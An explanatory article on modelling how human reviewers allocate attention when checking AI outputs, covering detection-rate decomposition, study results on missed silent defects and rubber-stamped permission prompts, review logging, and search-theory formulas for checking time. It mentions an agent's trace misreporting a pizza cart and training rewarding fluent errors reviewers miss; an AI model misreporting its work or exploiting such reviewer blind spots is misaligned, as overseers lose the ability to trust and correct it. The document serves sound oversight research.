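# Modelling human reviewers' attention and choices when overseeing AI outputs

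## The review task and the quantities a model must explain

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a report, a change to a program, a command that an AI agent proposes to run on someone's computer, or one of two answers to the same question. The person checking it, called the reviewer, accepts, rejects, corrects or ranks it. Organisations use review to stop errors before they do damage. AI developers also use it to learn what people want so they can train their systems accordingly.

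Both uses are limited by reviewers' time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, expresses this limit as an inequality. If V outputs arrive in a period, each needs L hours of review at the required depth, and the reviewers have C hours between them, then full review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. Otherwise the coverage ratio C/(VL) falls below one, and reviewers must either skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. For example, a team with 8 reviewer-hours a day can properly check 16 reports if each takes half an hour. If 48 arrive, the coverage ratio is one third, and the team has an average of ten minutes per report.

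A reviewer may approve an output after reading all of it and being satisfied, or after reading a third of it and finding nothing wrong there. Someone who sees only the approval can't tell which happened.

### Three common review tasks

One review task is to approve finished work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent has finished changing a codebase, the automated tests pass, and a reviewer is reading a compact diff (a list of the changed lines). The available record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Jarmak adds that in a large organisation's code, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73.9% said they manually review an agent's changes, and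 67.0% said they check its logs or reasoning trace. These self-reports don't show how much of each change people read.

Another review task is approving an agent's actions as they come. The agent asks for permission before running a command or editing a file, so the reviewer makes dozens or hundreds of small decisions instead of one large one. Of the 107 people Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

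Reviewers seem to read less carefully than they say they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results should be discounted somewhat, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several of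 its plans on 14 August 2026. Developers protecting their own files may well refuse more often, but their refusal rate would have to be much higher than 13.6% to come near the share of people who say they read carefully.

In the remaining task, an AI developer shows the reviewer a question and two answers and records which answer the reviewer prefers, for use in training. The choice only compares the answers, so if both contain the same false claim, the developer can't learn this from the choice, even if the reviewer noticed it.

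### One error, followed through the review

One example will serve for all the models. A reviewer receives an AI-written report with a summary, a table of figures, and an appendix containing the code that produced the figures. The reviewer has ten minutes, then approves the report or sends it back. That is too little time to check everything, and search theory addresses how best to divide it. Suppose the table lists sales of 250 in one year and 270 in the next, but wrongly gives the growth as 12% instead of 8%.

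Three things have to happen for the review to catch this. The reviewer has to examine the table, which means looking closely enough to be able to find the error (scrolling past doesn't count). The reviewer has to recognise that 12% is wrong. And the reviewer has to report it, by correcting the figure or sending the report back. Each step has a rate:

- The examination rate *e* is the probability that the reviewer examines the part.
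- The recognition rate *r* is the probability that the reviewer notices the error, given that the reviewer examined the part.
- The reporting rate *q* is the probability that the reviewer acts on the error, given that the reviewer noticed it.

The detection rate *d*, the share of all errors that review catches, is their product:

$$d = e \times r \times q$$

With *e* = 0.6, *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 1.0, the detection rate is 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.42. Out of 100 such errors, the reviewer never looks at 40, looks at 18 without noticing anything wrong, and catches 42.

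The rates can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each rate is conditional on the step before. But *e* must be the rate at which reviewers examine the parts that contain errors, which can differ a lot from the share of the material they cover. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) cites a study in which radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, but the region they searched contained 75% of the nodules. For those radiologists, *e* is nearer 0.75 than 0.26.

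In some settings examination is the only step that fails. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model, not a person, checked AI-drafted briefs with seeded errors, meaning errors that the experimenters had placed there on purpose. Allowed 0, 1, 3 or 9 lookups per brief, the model caught 0, 32, 48 and 100% of them. Wherever it checked the defective line it found the defect, so *r* and *q* were both 1 and the detection rate equalled the examination rate. (A single random lookup would have hit the defective line 15% of the time, so the model also had some idea of where to look.)

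People fail at recognition much more than that. In the best-known demonstration, which Wu and Wolfe recount, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the final case contained an inserted picture of a gorilla. Twenty didn't notice it, though their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. An approval prompt can produce the same failure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, and a reviewer can read every character of it without learning what the script will do.

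Reporting is the hardest step to define because the analyst has to decide which act counts as a report. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. If a low agreement score counts as a report, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. If a change to the expert's own rating counts as a report, the experts reported almost as often where the AI was right (17% of ratings) as where it was wrong (21%). The second measure is poor because an expert whose own rating was already correct had nothing to revise.

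Radiology researchers have distinguished such failures for longer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study that tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules. The researchers counted a miss as a search error if the clinician never fixated on the nodule, a recognition error if the gaze stayed near it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

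Shares of misses can be converted into rates once the detection rate is known. If a reviewer catches 42% of errors and the misses divide in those proportions, search failures account for 0.30 × 0.58, or about 17% of all errors, so *e* is about 0.83. The same arithmetic gives *r* ≈ 0.82 and *q* ≈ 0.62. These values are only rough analogues, because a radiologist who studies a nodule and judges it harmless has made a decision error, which differs from noticing a problem and not reporting it. The 600-millisecond cutoff is also doubtful because, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

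The separate rates matter because very different reviewers can have the same detection rate. All four reviewers below catch 42% of errors. The last column shows the detection rate each would reach with enough time to examine everything, if their recognition and reporting rates stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Examination | Recognition | Reporting | Detection | Detection with ample time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
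| Competent but hurried | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 42% | 70% |
| Thorough novice | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 42% | 42% |
| Expert who reads little | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42% | 100% |
| Expert who lets things pass | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 42% | 60% |

The expert who reads little would become a perfect reviewer if given more time. More time would not help the novice, who needs training or a clearer display. The expert who lets things pass probably needs an easier way to object. A manager who knows only the 42% can't tell which of these remedies to choose.

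### Utility, belief and the choice of a verdict

The rates describe whether an error survives. To explain why a reviewer stops checking, or approves a report after a partial check, a model also needs some account of what the reviewer wants and believes. Most of that account comes from four ideas in decision theory and statistics.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set one outcome's utility to 0. In this example, the reviewer's utility is 0 for sending the report back, +1 for approving a correct report, and −3 for approving a report with an error.

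A prior belief is the probability that a person assigns to something before looking. If two of this AI system's last ten reports contained errors, the reviewer might start with a prior of 20% that the new one does. Approving it unread then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. That is slightly better than sending it back, so a reviewer with these preferences and beliefs would lean towards approving it unread. Priors also affect where people search. Wu and Wolfe give the example of looking for a pepper grinder in one's own kitchen. People don't check the floor because the grinder is almost never there, so they fail to find it on the rare day that it is.

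Real people don't choose the better option every time, or at least they don't choose what an observer calculates to be the better option. The logit choice rule allows for this by making the probability of a choice rise smoothly with its advantage in utility:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_{\text{approve}} - U_{\text{send back}})}}$$

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the examination rate.) An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of approval, compared with 50% for no advantage and 95% for an advantage of 3. The randomness mostly represents influences on the choice that the observer can't see, so the reviewer needn't be choosing at random. The rule also fixes the unit of utility, since doubling every utility would make the predicted choices more decisive.

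The Bradley–Terry model is the same rule applied to a comparison of two items. Each answer has a value *v*, and the log-odds of preferring one to the other (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) equal the difference in their values:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = v_A - v_B$$

A difference in value of 1.1 corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1, so reviewers pick A about 75% of the time. Analysts mostly use the model in reverse, inferring a difference of 1.1 after reviewers choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons. If B beats a third answer, C, by the same margin, the model implies odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, a 90% chance, even if no one has compared A and C.

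Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI systems, relies on this reverse use. A developer collects many comparisons from reviewers and fits a reward model, a program that scores answers so that differences in score predict the reviewers' choices. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly, using the scores in place of reviewers' judgments. If reviewers tend to pick a fluent answer whose error they never noticed, training will push the system towards producing more such answers.

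### Two questions for the models

Models of review have to answer two questions, and neither has an answer in the verdicts alone.

An observer can't infer what a reviewer wants from choices alone, because reviewers with different beliefs and preferences can choose the same way. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of an error at 10% and values approving a faulty report at −3. Approving unread is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If another puts the chance at 20% but values approving a faulty report at −1, approving unread is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 again. Under the logit rule both approve 65% of the time, although the first expects fewer errors and the second minds them less. Repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers of permission systems against treating them as stable preferences. Limited attention can make choices misstate preferences in other ways too,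 and reinforcement learning from human feedback inherits these errors.

*How many errors do reviewers miss?* In the notation of *Flow-by-Flow*, if V outputs each contain an error with probability *p* and reviewers detect each error with probability *d*, they catch V*pd* errors and miss V*p*(1 − *d*) on average. The institution observes only the errors they catch. Suppose reviewers catch 42 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the error rate is 10% and the detection rate is 42%, they missed 58 errors. If the error rate is 4.2% and the detection rate is 100%, they missed none. If the error rate is 42% and the detection rate is 10%, they missed 378. Collecting more counts of caught errors would not distinguish these cases. In statistical terms, the number of missed errors is not identified from the number caught, and estimating it requires another source of information, such as seeded errors or a record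 of what the reviewers looked at.

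## Recording what reviewers look at

Verdicts alone can't give the examination, recognition and reporting rates, so a model of attention also needs a record of the review. The record should show which parts of an output appeared on the reviewer's screen, which parts the reviewer opened, how long they spent on each and in what order. For the AI-written report, it might show that the reviewer spent seven minutes on the summary and three on the table, never opened the appendix, and approved the report.

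Instruments can record only outward signs that a reviewer is examining something, such as which file is open or where the reviewer's gaze rests. One way to judge these signs is to collect several from the same people and see which ones correlate with catching errors.

### A study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

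The researchers logged prompts, edits, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart activity and breathing. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the final code and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has an outcome, or 39%. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents didn't help.

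The logs also show where the checking failed. In one task the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65. But in 23 of those they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 and fixed it in 26. (The other two fixes came about outside this sequence.)

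If we count producing such evidence as examination, the examination rate is 35/71 (0.49) and the recognition rate is 30/35 (0.86). The first rate is probably too low and the second too high, because someone who read the faulty line and saw nothing wrong may have left no trace in the log. Both rates also depend heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

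### Time, scrolling and clicks

Time on task is the easiest of these measures to collect, and it can also be evidence about preferences. It seemed to work well in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

However, participants who found a defect then had to repair it and retest the code, and the recorded time included this work. Some of the extra five minutes is therefore a result of finding the defect, not a cause. A log can reduce this problem by marking when the reviewer first objects or edits something, so that an analyst can separate time spent searching from time spent fixing.

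A long viewing time can also mean that the reviewer turned to something else. Someone who opens the table and answers email for eight minutes produces the same total as someone who spends eight minutes recalculating every figure. The usual remedy is to discard long stretches without input, but this can also discard the most careful reading. Participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. It's safer to record whether the document was in the foreground and to record idle time separately.

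Scrolling records put an upper limit on what a reviewer could have examined. If the appendix never appeared on screen, the reviewer didn't examine it, but if it did appear, they may have scrolled straight past. Clicks are slightly better evidence because the reviewer chose to open something. The amount of activity is a poor guide, since keystroke rate, deletions, cursor travel and cursor speed were about the same whether participants fixed the defect or missed it.

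### Sources opened and tests run

When a reviewer opens a cited source or runs a test, an analyst can ask whether that action could have revealed the error. Records of these actions are therefore more useful than records of time or clicks, provided they include what the reviewer opened or tested and the result.

A log that only counts checks can miss improvements in how well reviewers recognise defects. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of cases both before and after this feedback, but the share of cases in which they recognised the silent defect rose from 31% to 54%, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

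A log can also make delegated checking look like the reviewer's own. Some participants asked the agent to handle edge cases or write tests. That can work if the reviewer understands what the tests cover, but the log entry looks the same whether or not they do.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker can show which line of a document a person is looking at. It divides the recording into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot for roughly 200 milliseconds or more, and saccades, the jumps between them. Researchers usually use total fixation time to measure how long someone attended to a part of the document, and treat short saccades as a sign of detailed reading.

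Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used both measures to test whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. They gave 32 software practitioners four Python files to review. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with the label and others saw the same segment without it.

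Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line segment and 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex one of 25 lines. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their saccades (the eye's jumps between fixations) didn't change.

It's unclear what the extra time achieved, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found. The label also highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to check whether they matched. The extra time may therefore reflect this comparison as well as suspicion of AI.

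A long fixation has the same ambiguity. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, note that a higher average fixation duration may mean that a person is struggling to extract information. A reviewer whose gaze stays on the growth figure may be checking the arithmetic, or may not understand the table. A reviewer can also fixate on something without noticing it, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla did.

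Gaze measures also differ so much between people that pooling their data can reverse the apparent effect. In the coding-agent study, participants made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they fixed the silent defect (147) than on tasks where they missed it (167). But the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed another made about 7 more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The pooled result came at least partly from differences between people, so a model that uses gaze needs to compare each reviewer with their own baseline. Even then, Dissanayake and colleagues found no gaze measure that was reliable on its own, and the heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

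### Questions asked afterwards

Reviewers' stated confidence is a weak indicator of whether they caught the errors. In the second half of the coding-agent study, average confidence was 4.22 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 3.94 when they had missed it. Seeing their earlier results had barely changed how well their confidence matched their performance.

Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked works better, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. The 16 participants with one success and one failure rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Participants who generally rated themselves high didn't spend more time or run more tests than those who rated themselves low. Thoroughness ratings have the same weakness as time on task, though. Participants gave them after finishing, and someone who has just found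 a defect has good reason to feel thorough.

People are also poor witnesses to what influenced them. Yabesi and colleagues had 37 students review patches to a Java program and varied whether each patch carried a high or low priority label. The label affected how long the students took and how highly they rated the patch's quality, but they didn't report that it had influenced their decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patches weren't presented as AI-written and the paper describes its own method inconsistently. (One passage has the participants fixing two bugs with a colleague or an AI assistant instead of reviewing six patches.)

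### Three studies of people checking a computer-use agent

People who build AI agents often assume that reviewers will catch errors if they can see everything the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. Magentic-UI leaves a trace of its work, which is a written list of steps with summaries and screenshots.

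In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time.

- *Ordering a pizza.* One of nine completed attempts went wrong. The participant had added two side dishes, and the trace reported three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two.
- *Listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers.* Five of ten attempts went wrong, mostly because the agent didn't scroll to a section of recipes whose heading was visible on the page.
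- *Calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes.* Ten of twelve attempts went wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State.

Not all of these were failures to notice. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. In a log of pages viewed, that would look the same as not noticing.

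For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary to put beside the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, and marked each requirement the agent had met. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

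| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may reflect easier or harder tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. Some participants also didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same claim.

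The third study compared the original trace with a new interface built around the specification. Reviewers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged two correct and two wrong answers with each interface. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The effect sizes below are differences in means divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

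| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they caught the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

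The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, half of them on wrong answers. The reported percentages and average ratings imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the new interface.

The new interface may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and it seems to have made them more confident about the 11 they missed. A likely reason is that the interface's marks came from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly reported as met got a green tick. The rise in confidence is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero. It barely does so, and the calculation treats several judgments by one person as independent. The result is a reason to measure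 confidence when testing a review interface, but not a reliable estimate of how much such interfaces raise it.

Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. A reviewer of the AI-written report who did the same would find that 12% should be 8%, but might never check whether the sales figures of 250 and 270 were right.

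### Approval rates for agents' requests

Developers of AI agents already have a large record of how often users, acting as reviewers, approve what an agent asks to do. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they evidently do object to some things. But a user may reject a plan because they've changed their mind or want more detail, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

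An approval rate also leaves out actions that ran without anyone being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes an earlier Anthropic study, gives a similar figure for new users, who approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users give the agent more freedom.

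The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, a user's rules let 800 through automatically, and the user approves 194 of the remaining 200. The user's approval rate is 97%, but they had a chance to examine only 20% of the actions. If the rules cover mostly harmless commands, the remaining 200 are riskier than average, so a 97% approval rate is more worrying than it would be for a random sample.

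### A minimum log

Most organisations can't put eye trackers on their reviewers, and the evidence so far gives them little reason to. A review system can record the following without special equipment.

| Record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What was shown | Version 3 of the report: summary, table and appendix |
| What was opened | Summary and table; no sources opened and no tests run |
| For how long | Summary 7 min, table 3 min, appendix 0 min; 2 min idle |
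| In what order | Summary, table, summary |
| The verdict | Approved without corrections |
| Independent check | Chosen at random; the checker found that growth of 12% should be 8% |

The log should include the exact version of each output the reviewer saw, since an AI system can rewrite a report between viewings. It should also list the actions that a rule approved automatically. If the reviewer runs a test, the log should keep the input and the result.

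Order matters within a review, because a reviewer who sees the summary first may read the table expecting it to agree. It may also matter from one review to the next. In the coding-agent study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people and the tasks differed, so the real drop may be much smaller. Investigating it would require a log of the task order.

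The independent check is the only item in the log that shows whether the verdict was right. The system should choose outputs for it at random from both the approved and the rejected, because rechecking only what reviewers flagged would never reveal an error they had approved. The checker needs enough time to examine everything and shouldn't see the first verdict. The check supplies the data for estimating missed errors and also makes the rest of the log easier to interpret. In the example, the reviewer had the table open for three minutes and still approved the wrong growth figure. If the error had been in the appendix, which the reviewer never opened, the same verdict would have been a failure to examine it.

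## Modelling how long reviewers check and which parts they choose

The reviewer in the example log spent seven minutes on the summary, three on the table and none on the code. Whether that was a good use of ten minutes depends on how likely each part was to contain an error, how much harm the error would do, and how long the error would take to find. Search theory combines these quantities. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed much of it to help the US Navy decide where to look for targets at sea, and a reviewer deciding where to look for errors has much the same problem.

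### The chance of finding an error in a given time

Suppose the table contains an error. In the simplest search model, a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is as likely to find it in the next second as in any other, however long they've been looking. If κ (kappa) is the mean time to find the error, their chance of finding it in a short time Δt is Δt/κ. Write F(t) for the probability that they have found it after t minutes. Then

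$$F(t+\Delta t) = F(t) + [1-F(t)]\,\frac{\Delta t}{\kappa}$$

The added term is the probability that the reviewer hasn't found the error by time t but finds it in the next Δt. As Δt shrinks, this becomes a differential equation whose solution is the exponential detection law:

$$F(t) = 1-\exp(-t/\kappa)$$

With κ = 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of such errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. F(t) combines the examination and recognition rates, and the model sets the reporting rate to 1.

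Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives the exponential law for an aircraft that flies over the sea in random directions. The longer it flies, the more often it crosses water it has already searched, so its returns diminish. An aircraft flying perfectly parallel tracks never searches the same water twice. Its chance of success grows linearly and reaches 100% when it has covered the whole area. After the same amount of flying, the random search has only a 63% chance of success. Braga expects real searches to fall between the two and treats the exponential law as the cautious estimate. Poor navigation can bring even a systematic search close to the random result.

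A reviewer who compares every figure with its source and ticks it off is closer to the searcher who follows parallel tracks. Someone who reads through a report looking for anything odd is closer to the random searcher, because they reread some passages and skip others.

### How long to check one part

*Counting the Bandages* uses the exponential law to calculate how long a reviewer should check a single output. It measures all costs in minutes. The output contains an error with probability p. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and c minutes to deal with later if they don't. The expected total cost of checking for t minutes is

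$$t + p\,[F(t)\,R + (1-F(t))\,c]$$

One more minute of checking costs a minute. It saves c − R minutes if an error is present, has survived so far and turns up in that minute, which has a probability of about (p/κ)exp(−t/κ). The reviewer should continue until the expected saving has fallen to one minute:

$$\frac{p(c-R)}{\kappa}\exp(-t/\kappa)=1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t^* = \kappa\ln\frac{p(c-R)}{\kappa}$$

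If p(c − R)/κ is less than 1, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, and the reviewer should approve the output unread. The break-even error rate is therefore κ/(c − R). In the paper's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes (R = 10) and a missed error takes ten hours to undo (c = 600), so the break-even rate is 5/590, or 0.85%.

Someone still has to show that the AI's error rate is that low. To be 95% confident that it's below 0.85%, an organisation would need to thoroughly check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors.

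Here is what the formula gives for AI systems of different quality.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 5.0 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the number of missed errors doesn't change. The reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that point depends on κ, c and R but not on the AI. With a better AI, the reviewer starts closer to the stopping point and reaches it sooner, so the improvement only shortens the review. Missed errors start to fall only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer doesn't check at all.

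An organisation that wants fewer missed errors would do better to make checking easier, for instance by having the AI link each figure to its source. Halving κ halves the break-even rate, which in turn halves missed errors to 4.2 per 1,000 outputs. For an AI with a 10% error rate, it also cuts the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At a 1% error rate, it raises the best checking time from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because more errors become worth looking for.

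The formula measures effort and harm as the reviewer feels them. If a missed error loses the organisation 600 minutes but only leads to an awkward conversation for the reviewer, which feels as bad to them as losing 60 minutes, their break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%, so they would approve almost anything from a reasonably good AI without reading it.

### What over-trust costs

A reviewer who believes the AI is better than it is will stop checking too early. Suppose the true error rate is 20% and the reviewer thinks it's 2%. They check each output for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, which saves 11.5 minutes, but they miss 85 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 8.5. Averaged over all outputs, the extra missed errors waste 45 minutes more per output than repairing them would have taken, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per output.

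In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses

$$\kappa\,(m-1-\ln m)$$

minutes per output. This holds as long as they still do some checking. If the true rate is 5% and they believe it's 0.5%, they don't check at all, and the loss is 15.6 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold costs much less, about 7 minutes, because the reviewer only wastes time. A reviewer who is unsure how good the AI is should therefore lean towards distrust.

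Over-trust looks good to anyone timing the review, because tenfold over-trust cuts checking and repair time by about 12 minutes per output. The 45-minute loss occurs later, often in another department.

### Which assumptions matter

The constant number of missed errors depends heavily on the exponential law. Suppose instead that the reviewer works through the output systematically, recognises every error they reach and needs ten minutes to check it all. The mean time to find an error is still five minutes, but every minute of checking is now equally productive, so the reviewer should check everything or nothing. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* mostly did one or the other. Checking everything is worthwhile if the error rate is above 10/590, or 1.7%. A better AI can therefore lead to more missed errors, even when the reviewer knows its exact error rate. If the rate falls from 5%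 to 1.5%, the reviewer stops checking and missed errors rise from zero to 15 per 1,000 outputs.

The claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse is more robust. *Counting the Bandages* repeats the calculation with two other detection curves. In one, the rate of finding errors falls over time, as it might if the easy ones turn up first, and in the other it rises. With these curves, missed errors no longer stay constant as the AI improves, but in 12 comparisons over-trust never lengthened the review or reduced missed errors. The paper proves the same for any detection curve, since a reviewer who thinks errors are rare expects less from every minute of checking. De Guenin (1961) had already questioned the exponential law in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*. He thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but not for some other uses, and showed how to divide effort under any detection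 curve.

In the formula, the reviewer also fixes the checking time in advance and uses all of it, even after finding an error. A reviewer who stops at the first error should instead search until they find one or the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%. That reviewer misses 8.4 errors per 1,000 outputs at a 2% error rate, 7.7 at 10% and 6.0 at 30%. Slightly more errors get through with a better AI because the reviewer finds an error in fewer outputs and, in the model, each output has at most one error, so a review that finds one misses nothing.

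That last assumption is doubtful for a long report. If errors come in groups, a reviewer who stops at the first one will leave the rest uncorrected. The model also assumes that repairs always work and that reviewers never raise false alarms. False alarms would mostly add time.

### Dividing time among several parts

The parts of a report differ in how risky they are and how hard they are to check. Koopman (1957) worked out how to divide a fixed amount of search effort among several places. Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, recast this as a convex programming problem, so any division that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Iida (1984) gave each place its own search rate and reward and penalised the searcher for time spent, which brings the model close to document review.

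For each part i, let pᵢ be the probability of an error, Lᵢ the loss from missing it (beyond the cost of repair) and κᵢ the mean time to find it. Spending tᵢ minutes on each part reduces the expected loss by

$$\sum_i p_i L_i\,[1-\exp(-t_i/\kappa_i)]$$

The return on another minute in part i is (pᵢLᵢ/κᵢ)exp(−tᵢ/κᵢ). If one part offers a higher return than another, moving a little time to it reduces the loss. In the best division, therefore, every part the reviewer checks has the same return, written λ, and no unchecked part offers more than λ even for its first minute. This gives

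$$t_i = \kappa_i \ln\frac{p_i L_i}{\kappa_i\,\lambda}$$

for each part that starts above λ, and zero for the others. The reviewer sets λ so that the times add up to the time available.

Suppose the running example has these values.

| Part | Error probability | Loss if missed | κ (min) | Expected loss | Return at the start, per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 0.05 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
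| Table | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Code | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The reviewer should start with the summary and the table, even though the code carries the largest expected loss, because a minute spent on either does twice as much good as a minute spent on the code. To keep their returns equal, the reviewer should spend five minutes on the table for every minute on the summary. After 4.2 minutes both returns have fallen to 1, the same as the code's, and the reviewer should then start checking the code.

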